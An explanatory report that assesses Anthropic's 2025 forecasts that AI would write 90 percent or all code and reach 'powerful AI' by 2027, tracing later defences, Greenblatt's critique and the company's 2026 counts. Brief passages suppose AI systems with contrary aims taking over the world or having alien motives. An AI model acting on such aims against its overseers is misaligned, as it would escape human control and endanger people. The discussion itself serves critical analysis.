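# Anthropic's predictions that AI would write nearly all code and match a "country of geniuses" by 2027

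## The two forecasts and the terms needed to judge them

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made two forecasts about AI. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Anthropic expected that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Powerful AI is Amodei's term for a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He also calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

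Anthropic develops large language models and sells them under the name Claude. These models learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded the company in 2021 with five former colleagues from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest public offering on record (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026).

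Amodei made the code forecast on March 10, 2025, in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. Counting from that date, he predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code between June 10 and September 10, 2025, and "essentially all" of it by March 10, 2026.

The forecast of powerful AI in late 2026 or 2027 comes from the recommendations for a national AI plan that Anthropic (2025) sent to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy four days before the interview. That period has just begun and ends on December 31, 2027, though Amodei and the company have also given other dates.

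### What "powerful AI" means

The definition predates the submission and comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay on the good that AI could do. Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, remarked that such companies can sound like propagandists when they praise it. He disliked the usual term, artificial general intelligence, which he found vague and full of science-fiction baggage, so he listed the properties of the AI he had in mind. He thought it would probably be similar in form to the language models of 2024, though it might be several models working together.

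The system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could meet this standard even if people stayed ahead in some fields. Amodei's examples of what it could do are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels, and writing difficult codebases (all the code behind a piece of software) from scratch. He uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity.

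The system also has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can use these to take directions from people and give them, order materials, direct experiments, or make a video. Amodei adds that it does all of this more skillfully than the most capable humans in the world. This is probably the most demanding part of the definition, because a model that proved new theorems but made mistakes on an expense form would not meet it.

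A powerful AI works alone on assigned tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, and asks questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design robots for its own use.

The remaining properties concern scale. The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, a number Amodei matched to the size of the computer clusters he expected by about 2027. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In a footnote, Amodei estimated that the AI systems of 2024 already worked at about that speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or work together as people do, with some groups perhaps specially trained for particular jobs.

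Anthropic's version for the White House, five months later, is looser. It lists intellect, interfaces, long autonomous work and control of physical equipment, but omits the copies, the speed and the requirement to be more skilled than the most capable humans at every remote task. It also asks for intellect "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel Prize winners, where Amodei had written "smarter than". A system could therefore satisfy the company's list but not the essay's. The essay's list has the better claim to be the standard one because Amodei repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

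### The country of geniuses and its limits

The image of a country combines these properties. Millions of machines, each with the mind of a great scientist, thinking at ten or more times human speed and able to divide the work, would be more like a new nation of researchers than a single remarkable colleague. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagined 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as we do. He then asked what a national security adviser should worry about. He granted that the analogy is imperfect, since the motives of these geniuses might range from complete obedience to something quite alien.

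Amodei described limits on what the "country of geniuses" could do from the beginning. He wrote that it would not transform the world in seconds or days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". His main reason is that greater intelligence can't speed up many processes in the outside world. Cells and animals don't grow faster because the experimenter is cleverer, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each builds on the last, so a cure for cancer may take some minimum time however intelligent its discoverers are. Data can also be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better until someone built a bigger accelerator. Some systems are chaotic, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, and even a very powerful AI could predict their behavior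 only marginally further ahead than people can now. Laws, clinical-trial rules and people's habits would also slow the AI down, and it could not break the laws of physics.

He expected some of these constraints to loosen with time, for instance if AI devised laboratory methods that made animal experiments unnecessary. He estimated that biology would make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual rate. He was very skeptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year.

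The arrival of powerful AI and its effects on the world are separate events. Amodei's 5 to 10 years for those effects begin when the system exists, so if cancer is still uncured at the end of 2027, that will be almost no evidence about whether powerful AI has arrived.

### Writing code and doing the engineer's job

Powerful AI would be able to do everything a software engineer does at a computer. The code forecast concerns one part of that work, writing the code.

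Suppose an online shop wants customers to be able to return goods through its website. Someone first specifies the feature, including which goods can be returned, within how many days, who pays the postage and what happens if the customer used a discount. Engineers settle on a design, and someone writes the code, the instructions that the computer will carry out. Engineers then test the code, mostly with small programs that run it and compare its results with the right answers. A colleague reviews the change, reading it for mistakes, security holes and clashes with the rest of the system. If the reviewer approves, an engineer merges it, adding it to the shared codebase from which the company builds its product. The company then operates the software, which means releasing it, watching for failures and repairing it, sometimes years later. People often have to return to the code or the specification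 along the way because a test fails or a reviewer is puzzled.

Merged code is code that has passed review and entered the shared codebase. Much code is never merged. For example, an engineer may need a script to rename a thousand files or draw one chart, run it once and throw it away. The AI share of code is the number of lines AI wrote divided by the total number of lines in a stated body of code, so it depends on whether such scripts are included. Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines in a month, of which AI wrote 6,000. The AI share of its merged code is 60 percent. If AI also wrote 30,000 lines of throwaway scripts for the team, the AI share of all its code is 36,000 out of 40,000, or 90 percent.

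The kind of tool matters too. Autocomplete guesses the next few words or lines as an engineer types, and the engineer decides at every step whether to accept the guess, change it or keep typing. A coding agent starts from a request in ordinary language, such as one for a returns button on the order page. It searches the codebase for the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and its tests, reads the error messages and corrects its work, repeating this until the tests pass or it gets stuck. The engineer receives a finished change to review. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was new when the company made its forecast, and Anthropic cited it, along with a new Claude model, as further evidence that powerful AI would arrive soon.

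An agent can write close to 100 percent of the code while people still decide what to build, judge the design, review the changes and take responsibility for the running system. Amodei made this distinction in the interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that programmers would still make the overall design decisions for the time being. End-to-end software engineering means the whole job, from deciding what to build to operating the system.

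Writing 90 percent of the code is a much weaker condition than doing 90 percent of an engineer's job, but the two are easily confused, partly because the same figure appears in discussions of both. In his 2024 essay, Amodei considered an AI that is better than people at 90 percent of a given job, and argued that the remaining 10 percent would expand to keep almost everyone employed. If an engineer spends a third of the week writing code, an AI that writes 90 percent of that code takes over at most 30 percent of the week, and the engineer saves less than that after spending time instructing the AI and checking its work. A count of lines is therefore a poor guide to the speed-up, meaning how much faster useful work gets done with AI than without it.

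### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is checkable if people who disagreed about it beforehand can agree afterwards on whether it came true. It needs a quantity, a scope and a date, as well as a probability, since few forecasters are certain. For example, a forecast that gives a 70 percent chance of at least one millimeter of rain at the airport on Tuesday includes all four.

A dry day does not refute a 70 percent forecast of rain, but it does count against the forecaster. A common way to measure this is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. A forecast hedged only with "I think" or "may" cannot be scored this way because it gives no numerical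 probability.

| | Code forecast | Forecast of powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 90 percent, then "essentially all" | A list of abilities, with numbers only for the copies and their speed |
| Scope | "The code", with no further detail | Most fields of knowledge, and the work that a person can do remotely |
| Date | June to September 2025, then March 2026 | "As soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| Probability | No number: "I think" for 90 percent, "may" for essentially all | No number in the submission; 70 or 80 percent in Amodei's interview, for a longer period |

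The scope of the code forecast is unclear. "The code" could mean all code written worldwide, code written at leading AI companies, or only Anthropic's code, and any of these could include every script or only merged code. Checking the worldwide version would require an estimate covering millions of programmers, most of whom publish none of their code, and only Anthropic can make the count needed to check the version limited to its own code.

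The powerful AI forecast is hard to judge because its threshold and date are loosely defined. Neither Amodei's essay nor the company's submission gives a test for whether a system matches Nobel Prize winners. It is also unclear whether a model that a company keeps for its own staff would count, or a system that lacked one property on the list. The lower bound "as soon as" has no matching upper bound, so the forecast, read literally, would not be wrong if powerful AI arrived in 2035.

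Amodei was more exact in the interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. He expected powerful AI in two, three or maybe four years, so by March 2029 at the latest, and put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. He made the code forecast a little later, in an answer about jobs, and gave no probability for it.

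## What Amodei said about code, and how he defended it

Amodei made the code forecast in answer to a question about jobs. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked him where he stood between two futures, one in which AI helps people do far more than they can now and one in which everyone sits on the sofa and lives on a basic income. Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two that would depend partly on policy, and he used programming as his example because AI was making some of its fastest progress there.

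According to the Council on Foreign Relations's transcript, Amodei said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" about AI writing 90 percent of the code, but said only that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Someone who says "I think we'll be there" considers the outcome more likely than not, while someone who says "we may be" could believe it has a 30 percent chance. If people were still writing a fifth of all code in March 2026, the first claim would have been wrong, but the second would only seem less well judged.

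He immediately added that programmers would still specify what the program was for and the conditions it had to meet, make the overall design decisions, work out how new code fitted with code that others had written, and use common sense to judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as people had to do these small pieces. He also expected AI to take over "all those little islands" of human work eventually, until it could do everything that people can, in every industry. He gave no date for this, although it bears more directly than the rest of his answer on whether programmers keep their jobs.

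Much of the press dropped the "may". Fore (2025) quoted the second sentence correctly in the body of the Fortune article *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, but the caption under Amodei's photograph stated that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year, and a summary line had tech leaders warning that this was only months away. In the same week, Entrepreneur reported him as saying that AI would write "every line of code within the next year", then quoted his actual words in the next paragraph. A reader of either piece could easily have concluded that Amodei had firmly predicted the end of human coding by March 2026.

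The same coverage included a lower estimate from Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM. He told an audience at the SXSW festival that AI could write perhaps 20 to 30 percent of code, because automated programming suits some simple jobs but makes no sense for many others. Krishna was evidently talking about code in general, as was Amodei in Fore's paraphrase, which refers to "all the code produced".

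### Whose code he meant

Amodei left the scope of his forecast open, and it has at least four readings that differ in how hard the forecast was to meet and in what it would imply about jobs.

The broadest reading of the forecast covers all code in the world, including homework, hobby projects and scientists' data analysis. A short program can print a million lines of code that nobody wants, so any count needs a rule about which lines matter. With a sensible rule, the forecast is extremely demanding, because most of the world's programmers would have had to change how they work within six months.

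A second reading, which fits the conversation best, covers only professional code, the code people write for pay. Froman had asked about employment, Amodei spoke of "the programmer" in general, and he ended by saying that the same thing would happen in every industry. The share of code that AI writes at one company would be an odd answer to Froman's question. On this reading, the forecast, if correct, would have mattered to millions of programmers, although they would still have had the design and specification work that Amodei described.

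He could also have meant code at AI companies, which adopt the tools early and employ people who know how to use them. Even there, AI was writing far less than 90 percent of the code. At Google, one of the largest, it was producing a little more than 25 percent of new code, according to a figure from chief executive Sundar Pichai that Fore cited in the same article.

On the narrowest reading, the forecast covers only Anthropic's own code. Amodei introduced it with the words "what we are finding", which may mean that he was extrapolating from what he saw at work. Read this way, the forecast has little bearing on the job market and is partly a statement of intent. Anthropic sells a coding agent and can raise the AI share of its own code by telling its engineers to use the product for everything, but it has no such control over code at a bank or a hospital.

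### The deadline and the first defenses

The six months ended on September 10, 2025. A few days earlier, Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew of The Information (2025) had asked Claude about the forecast for *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*, and Claude graded it F. Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI was generating about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production, meaning software in actual use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for any exact figure, but these estimates are so far below 90 percent that even a large error would not make the forecast correct. Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of a startup that builds an AI data scientist, told Palazzolo and Drew that it would not be surprising if AI was writing or first drafting 90 percent of the code for the parts of websites and apps that users see, but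 gave a much lower estimate for the code that runs behind them.

Other outlets reached the same verdict. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* (2025) called the prediction nowhere near reality in the rest of its headline, and judged it as a claim about the whole industry. A TIME newsletter that September called it "proven incorrect" but added that AI had improved far beyond what skeptics had thought possible.

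Amodei first defended his prediction that same month, saying that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research quotes the remark in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). Amodei recalled predicting something like this three or six months earlier, and complained that people thought he had been wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

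This narrows the forecast to a scope Amodei had not mentioned in March and replaces 90 percent with a range that starts at 70. At 70 percent, people write three times as much of the code by hand as they do at 90 percent. The complaint about firing engineers is fair, since he had said in March that programmers would still have plenty to do, but it does not address the criticism made that month. Palazzolo and Drew had compared the forecast with estimates of how much code AI was writing, not with how many engineers still had jobs.

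In October he made a stronger claim on stage with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. As Greenblatt quotes the exchange, Amodei recalled his forecast and acknowledged that some people thought it was wrong, but said it "is absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether this meant that the model was writing 90 percent of all code at Anthropic. Amodei replied, "on many teams, you know, not uniformly".

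Amodei took back much of his claim in this reply. If AI writes 90 percent of the code on half of a company's teams and 30 percent on the other half, and all the teams write equal amounts, then AI writes 60 percent of the company's code. It would still be true that AI writes 90 percent of the code on many teams. Amodei added the qualification only because Benioff asked.

Few people who read about the exchange will have learned of the qualification. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) stated the figure for the whole company and reported that Amodei had confirmed his prediction. Others at Anthropic were leaving out the qualification too, so this time the press was not solely to blame. Kate Jensen, the company's head of Americas, said in an interview that Salesforce recorded at the same conference that Claude was writing "90% of the code we write today".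 Jensen gave the figure as part of a sales pitch, just after mentioning that Salesforce would give Claude Code to its entire engineering team, and expected Salesforce to be able to report the same share very soon.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* (2025), Amodei also described teams on the same occasion as roughly ten times more productive. He argued that a company whose code was 90 percent AI-written would usually need "just as many software engineers", or more, because each could accomplish more. They would spend their time reviewing code, supervising AI and working on the hardest problems. His argument about jobs agrees with what he said in March about the near term, but the claim of tenfold productivity was new and much bolder than the forecast itself.

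### Greenblatt's assessment

Greenblatt examined these claims in detail later in October. He works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that may not do what people want. He is not skeptical of AI in general, and estimates there is about a 20 percent chance that AI systems with aims contrary to ours will take over the world within ten years.

He took the forecast to be about Anthropic, which he called the charitable interpretation, and measured it by lines of merged code. He excluded code that models generate during training, code used only to train them, and most single-use scripts. He included the kind of extra work employees might have done themselves, such as web pages for viewing experiment results, even if nobody would have bothered to do it without AI.

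On this measure, Greenblatt estimated that AI was writing about 50 percent of the code at Anthropic. A minority of teams had reached about 90 percent. If one counted all code that was useful in any way, including one-off scripts, he thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50, but that it was hard to measure and depended heavily on what one included. He doubted that most people who heard Amodei understood him to mean this broader count. He therefore rejected the description "absolutely true", and he called an Anthropic employee's 90 percent figure, given at a conference, "straightforwardly false".

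Greenblatt had no count of lines of code, so his 50 percent is an informed estimate based on Amodei's public remarks, other sources and private conversations with Anthropic staff. He did state exactly what the figure referred to. Amodei could presumably have obtained a count, but he gave rough figures from memory, was less exact about what they referred to, and had a reason to favor high ones.

Amodei had not given a probability, so Greenblatt inferred one to judge how wrong the forecast was. He reasoned that someone who says "three to six months" probably thinks the event is equally likely to happen before or after some point in that range, perhaps 4.5 months. On that assumption, Amodei was giving about a 65 percent chance that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within six months. A 65 percent forecast of something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.42, clearly worse than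 the score for a 50 percent forecast.

Greenblatt expected AI to reach 90 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, or 9 to 15 months after the forecast. That is two to three times as long as the median he had inferred. He had predicted that Amodei would miss the deadline, and guessed that with a full set of probabilities he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. In this kind of scoring, a one-bit win means having given twice as much probability to what happened. If Amodei gave a 35 percent chance to missing the deadline, for example, someone who gave 75 percent would win by log₂(75/35), or about 1.1 bits, which is a modest margin.

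The later evidence fits Greenblatt's dates reasonably well. In late January 2026, more than ten months after the forecast, Anthropic said AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of its code company-wide, according to Fortune (2026). Since 90 percent was the top of the range in January, the average is unlikely to have reached it by the previous September. On the narrowest reading of his forecast, Amodei was probably right that AI's share would rise but wrong by some months about when it would reach 90 percent.

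Greenblatt also thought that having AI write 90 percent of code would be less impressive than it sounds. He expected it to make engineers much less than ten times as productive, and guessed less than twice. If AI does 90 percent of a job instantly and people do the other 10 percent at their old pace, they finish ten times as fast. A 90 percent share of code would therefore make engineers ten times as productive only if writing code were their whole job and they spent no time instructing the AI or checking its work. An engineer who spends only a third of the week writing code would work at most about 1.4 times as fast. Amodei's tenfold figure could still be right for a team that has reorganized its work around AI, but it doesn't follow from the share of code that AI writes.

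Greenblatt was more concerned about how Amodei had defended the forecast than about the forecast itself. Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his prediction had come true and AI was progressing quickly, and he had let a false impression stand. Greenblatt concluded that people should put little trust in Amodei's offhand statements, even about simple matters of fact, unless something more official backed them up. He feared that Anthropic would be just as slow to admit error about powerful AI. Part of the company's plan for reducing the risks of AI relies on people trusting what it says about AI, so he thought a habit of exaggeration would be damaging.

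He also acknowledged that Amodei is often misinterpreted, that many people ignored the "may" in the twelve-month claim, and that anyone who read the whole exchange with Benioff could get a nearly correct picture. He had said he trusted the precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. He asked the company to state the AI share of its code there or somewhere equally formal, and to explain what it had counted. In December Anthropic (2025) published a study that included a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, but the survey covered how they used Claude, not how many lines it had merged.

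Greenblatt also worried that criticism like his would teach executives not to make predictions. He praised Amodei for making some, promised to go out of his way to praise others who did the same, and asked for more forecasts covering the next 3 to 12 months. He would have preferred predictions about more meaningful quantities, such as which engineering tasks AI could do alone or how much it was speeding up Anthropic's engineers. Greenblatt seems right. People can fault the code forecast only because Amodei attached a number and a date to it, which most people who talk about the future of AI avoid doing.

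### Replies to the assessment

Greenblatt also posted *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* on a discussion forum, where several programmers replied. The most useful reply was that the total amount of code is not fixed. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, then gets an AI tool that is good at tests and charts and uses it to produce another 9,000 lines of them a week, most of which nobody would have written before. AI now writes 90 percent of the team's code, but the engineers still write their 1,000 lines. Another commenter proposed asking instead how much longer Anthropic would need to build the next Claude if its staff could not use the current one. That would measure what people want to know, but unlike a line count, it requires estimating something that never happens.

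Others observed that some lines matter more than others. One commenter had heard from an Anthropic employee that the 90 percent figure wasn't crazy, because "most of the work happens in the remaining 10%". Another imagined a company with nine simple web apps that AI had written entirely and one codebase of valuable algorithms that people had written mostly by hand. If all ten were the same size, AI would have written about 90 percent of the company's code but little of what made the company valuable. A third said Claude Code was writing more than 90 percent of their code, but mostly as a kind of automated keyboard under close supervision. They estimated that it did something interesting on its own perhaps 10 percent of the time.

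The programmers disagreed about whether even Greenblatt's 50 percent was plausible. One with more than 20 years' experience thought it was far too high, after repeatedly getting poor results from AI tools, and suspected that much of the AI-written code at any company was superfluous. Another had probably reached 50 percent months earlier. The second agreed that comments, error handling and tests inflate the count, sometimes to five times the length of the core code, but thought they were worth having. These accounts can't establish the average at Anthropic, but they show how much the AI share depended on the programmer and the project in late 2025.

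One reader of Redwood Research's blog objected instead that the gain seemed too small. If engineers review everything before merging it, the reader doubted that AI could write 90 percent of merged code and make them less than twice as productive, unless the quality of the code had collapsed. The reader would have been surprised by a gain of less than about four times. One answer is that the total amount of code is growing. The extra tests and charts may be good code but worth little, so merged lines multiply while useful output rises only somewhat.

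Greenblatt assumed that he was doing Amodei a favor by judging the forecast at Anthropic alone, but Anthropic may be an unusually hard case. AI does best on routine work, such as the forms and databases that thousands of companies build in much the same way. Building a leading AI model is more complex and less like anything in the AI's training data. One forum commenter argued that if AI were writing 90 percent of all code, one would expect it to be writing less than 90 percent at Anthropic.

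However, Anthropic's engineers had early access to the tools, knew them well, and had a commercial reason to use them on everything. Rough estimates from the autumn of 2025 suggest that these advantages mattered more. Greenblatt estimated that AI was writing about 50 percent of merged code at Anthropic, while Claude estimated 20 to 25 percent of production code in general. The argument is sensible in principle, but the narrow reading turned out to be more favorable to the forecast. Greenblatt accepted that one could reasonably take the forecast to be about all professional software engineering, and wrote that it would then look substantially worse.

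### From lines of code to the whole job

In January 2026, Amodei extended his predictions from writing code to the whole of a software engineer's job. He was speaking with Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Amodei whether he stood by his dates for powerful AI. According to the Forum's transcript, he said that some of his engineers no longer wrote any code and only edited what the model produced. He then said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from the model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end.

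This claim is much larger than the one about 90 percent of the code, because it includes the specifying and designing that he had reserved for people in March 2025. Amodei also hedged it more heavily, opening with "I think, I don't know" and adding a "might" and a "maybe". Fortune kept most of the hedging, writing that the industry "may be" six to twelve months away, which means between July 2026 and January 2027. As in March, he didn't specify where the model would do this work, so the same dispute about scope could easily arise again.

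Meanwhile, coverage of the original forecast was becoming more favorable. In early 2026 Mike Krieger, who leads a product group at Anthropic, said Claude was writing "effectively 100%" of the code for most of the company's products. ITPro, which had called Amodei's prediction far from reality in 2025, presented this as validating it. The two verdicts don't strictly conflict, since ITPro judged the forecast against the whole industry in 2025 and against one company in 2026, but someone who read only the later coverage would not know that the second test was easier.

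Amodei gave his fullest defense in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript of Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei says that AI is already almost there for software engineering, and Patel asks by what measure. Patel points out that compilers, the programs that translate programmers' code into instructions for the machine, already write all the lines that a computer actually runs, yet nobody thinks that they have replaced programmers. What matters is how much more productive people become. Amodei agreed. He said that people had repeatedly misunderstood his predictions about code, and set out a series of milestones, from the easiest to the hardest:

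1. AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code.
2. AI writes 100 percent of the lines.
3. AI does 90 percent of software engineers' tasks end to end, including compiling code, setting up computer clusters, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does 100 percent of the tasks that software engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

He called the first milestone "a very weak criterion" and said that going from 90 to 100 percent of lines makes a big difference to productivity. One likely reason is that an engineer who writes even a tenth of the code must stay closely involved in every change, while one who writes none can run several agents at once. He thought reaching the fourth milestone would not put engineers out of work, because they could take on new, higher-level tasks such as managing the AI, but he expected the fifth to come eventually.

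The ranking improves on the forecast of March 2025 because it separates claims that both Amodei and his critics had conflated. Each milestone, except perhaps the last, could in principle have its own measure and date. The ranking also makes the original forecast seem more modest than it did at the time. Amodei made that forecast while explaining why he was worried about jobs, and he gave no hint that he considered it a weak test, so people had reason to take it as a warning to programmers.

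Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", at Anthropic and among many of its customers. This claim is more careful than "absolutely true", and much narrower. From September 2025 onward, he defended the forecast only by pointing to his own company and to others that used its models. He did not claim in any of these remarks that AI was writing 90 percent of the world's code, or of the code that people write for a living. He also told Patel that he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, when it had been eleven. This was presumably a slip, but it would move the end of the six months from September to November or December, making a late success look nearly on time.

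Amodei also gave different dates in the two interviews of early 2026. He told Patel that, barring some disaster, he thought AI would be able to do end-to-end coding in "one or two years", which means between February 2027 and February 2028. In Davos, weeks earlier, he had suggested that it might be doing most or all of an engineer's work by January 2027 at the latest. The claims are not identical, and the Davos one was more tentative, but anyone holding Amodei to a date for the whole job has to choose between two periods that don't overlap.

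## Anthropic's own counts of the code Claude writes

Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to state the AI share of its code in a formal document and to explain what it had counted. In 2026 the company published two such figures, one in a June report and one in the prospectus for its share offering. Its employees also gave mostly higher figures on social media and on stage.

### One engineer, one team and the whole company

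In late January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had shipped 22 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) the day before and 27 the day before that. He put the share for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*, quoted the post and an Anthropic spokesperson who gave a lower estimate of 70 to 90 percent company-wide and about 90 percent for Claude Code itself.

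Cherny is a good source on his own code. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* reports that he said much the same on stage in June, when he thought he had gone eight months without writing a line by hand (Lichtenberg, 2026). That would put his last handwritten code in about October 2025. Another employee, whom Anthropic quoted anonymously, had stopped around the end of that year. The six months in Amodei's forecast ended on September 10, 2025, so some of the company's engineers seem to have stopped writing code by hand within a few months of that date. Cherny, who knows the tool better than almost anyone, was probably still writing a little by hand then.

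He is a weaker source on the company as a whole. He leads the team that makes the product and benefits if people believe it can do everything. The spokesperson also has an interest in a high figure, but the top of the spokesperson's range was about 10 points below his figure.

Mike Krieger's figure of "effectively 100%", from early 2026, was for most of Anthropic's products. It left out some products and, presumably, much of the code that the company uses to train its models and run its computers. His claim and the spokesperson's can both be true if Claude was writing much less of that other code. None of the published figures is broken down by team, so nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

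By June, Cherny was saying that Claude Code had written 100 percent of its own code, compared with the 90 percent the spokesperson gave in January. The share may well have risen that much in five months, but he was speaking off the cuff and may have been rounding up. He was also presumably talking about new code, since a codebase contains whatever people wrote in earlier years until someone replaces it.

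The press sometimes mixed up whose code a figure described. In mid-January, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) presented that share as Amodei's prediction turned into "an operational reality". Two weeks later, the spokesperson gave a range for the company with 90 percent as its upper end.

### The count of merged code

The first figure with a stated unit appeared in June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how far the company has automated its own work. They reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

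This is better evidence than a remark or a post, because it comes from records of merged lines and the company says what it counted. However, only Anthropic has the records, and it published a lower bound instead of the exact number.

The low starting figure makes Amodei's forecast look bolder than it did when he made it on March 10, 2025, weeks after the preview. If Claude had been writing about 3 percent of merged code, he was predicting a thirtyfold increase within six months, at least on the narrow reading that covers only Anthropic. The share passed 80 percent within about fifteen months, which is a large change in how a company works, though much slower than he expected. The starting figure may be somewhat too low, because before coding agents, staff pasted short snippets from chatbots into their editors, and a company would have trouble tracing that code back to Claude.

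In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its leaders had been saying 90 percent or more because their estimates included scripts and experimental code, while the count covers only lines that reach production. Greenblatt had drawn almost the same distinction the previous October, but the leaders had usually left it out in public.

The footnote also gives two reasons to think the count is too low. The system that attributes lines to Claude misses some of Claude's work. The lines not attributed to Claude also include code that no person wrote by hand, such as files that other software generates. For example, a generated file that lists the exact version of every component a product uses might be several thousand lines long.

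These problems could have a large effect on the reported share. Suppose a company merges 100,000 lines in a month and its system attributes 82,000 of them to Claude. Of the other 18,000, ordinary software generated 10,000, Claude wrote 2,000 that the system missed, and people wrote 6,000. The company would report a share of 82 percent. But people and Claude together wrote only 90,000 lines, and Claude wrote 84,000 of those, or 93 percent. Anthropic has not said how large its corrections would be, so this example shows only that a reported share in the low 80s is compatible with a true share above 90 percent.

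The count could also overstate Claude's share, though the footnote doesn't mention this. If an engineer rewrote half of Claude's draft before merging it, a simple system could still credit Claude with the whole change. Anthropic doesn't say how it handles such cases.

Two headlines about the report show how easily the two scopes get mixed up. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used the leaders' estimate, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the count. Both articles described the 80 percent correctly, but someone who saw only the headlines could have thought the outlets disagreed or the share had jumped by ten points.

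### The figure in the prospectus

Anthropic filed the first public version of its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. The French technology site LeMagIT covered it the next day in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90 percent of Claude's code is now written by Claude". In an amended version that followed on November 2, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

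Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company if its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstates an important fact or omits one that investors need to avoid being misled. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, so lawyers for several parties have reason to question a number before it goes into the filing. Answers to questions at a conference don't get this kind of review.

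The law also affects how companies phrase their claims. "More than 90 percent" is true whether the actual share is 91 or 99 percent, so a cautious lawyer would prefer it to an exact number that might be slightly wrong. A prospectus is therefore good evidence that the share was above the stated level but poor evidence of how far above.

The filing offers only limited assurance that the counts are accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *S-1/A-1* (the SEC's label for the amended version) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not passed judgment on the accuracy of the prospectus. Counts of code are not part of the financial statements, and even those were unaudited for the nine months to September, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Liability also depends on the wording in force when the registration takes effect, and Anthropic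 was still revising the document on November 17, when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Even so, Anthropic had much more to lose from an error in the filing than from one in a blog post.

Anthropic's motives were mixed. Reporting that Claude writes a high share of the company's code advertises Claude Code, but Anthropic gave the figure while warning that AI might soon accelerate its research dramatically and create safety risks. Exaggerating the figure would have made both the product's abilities and the risk seem greater.

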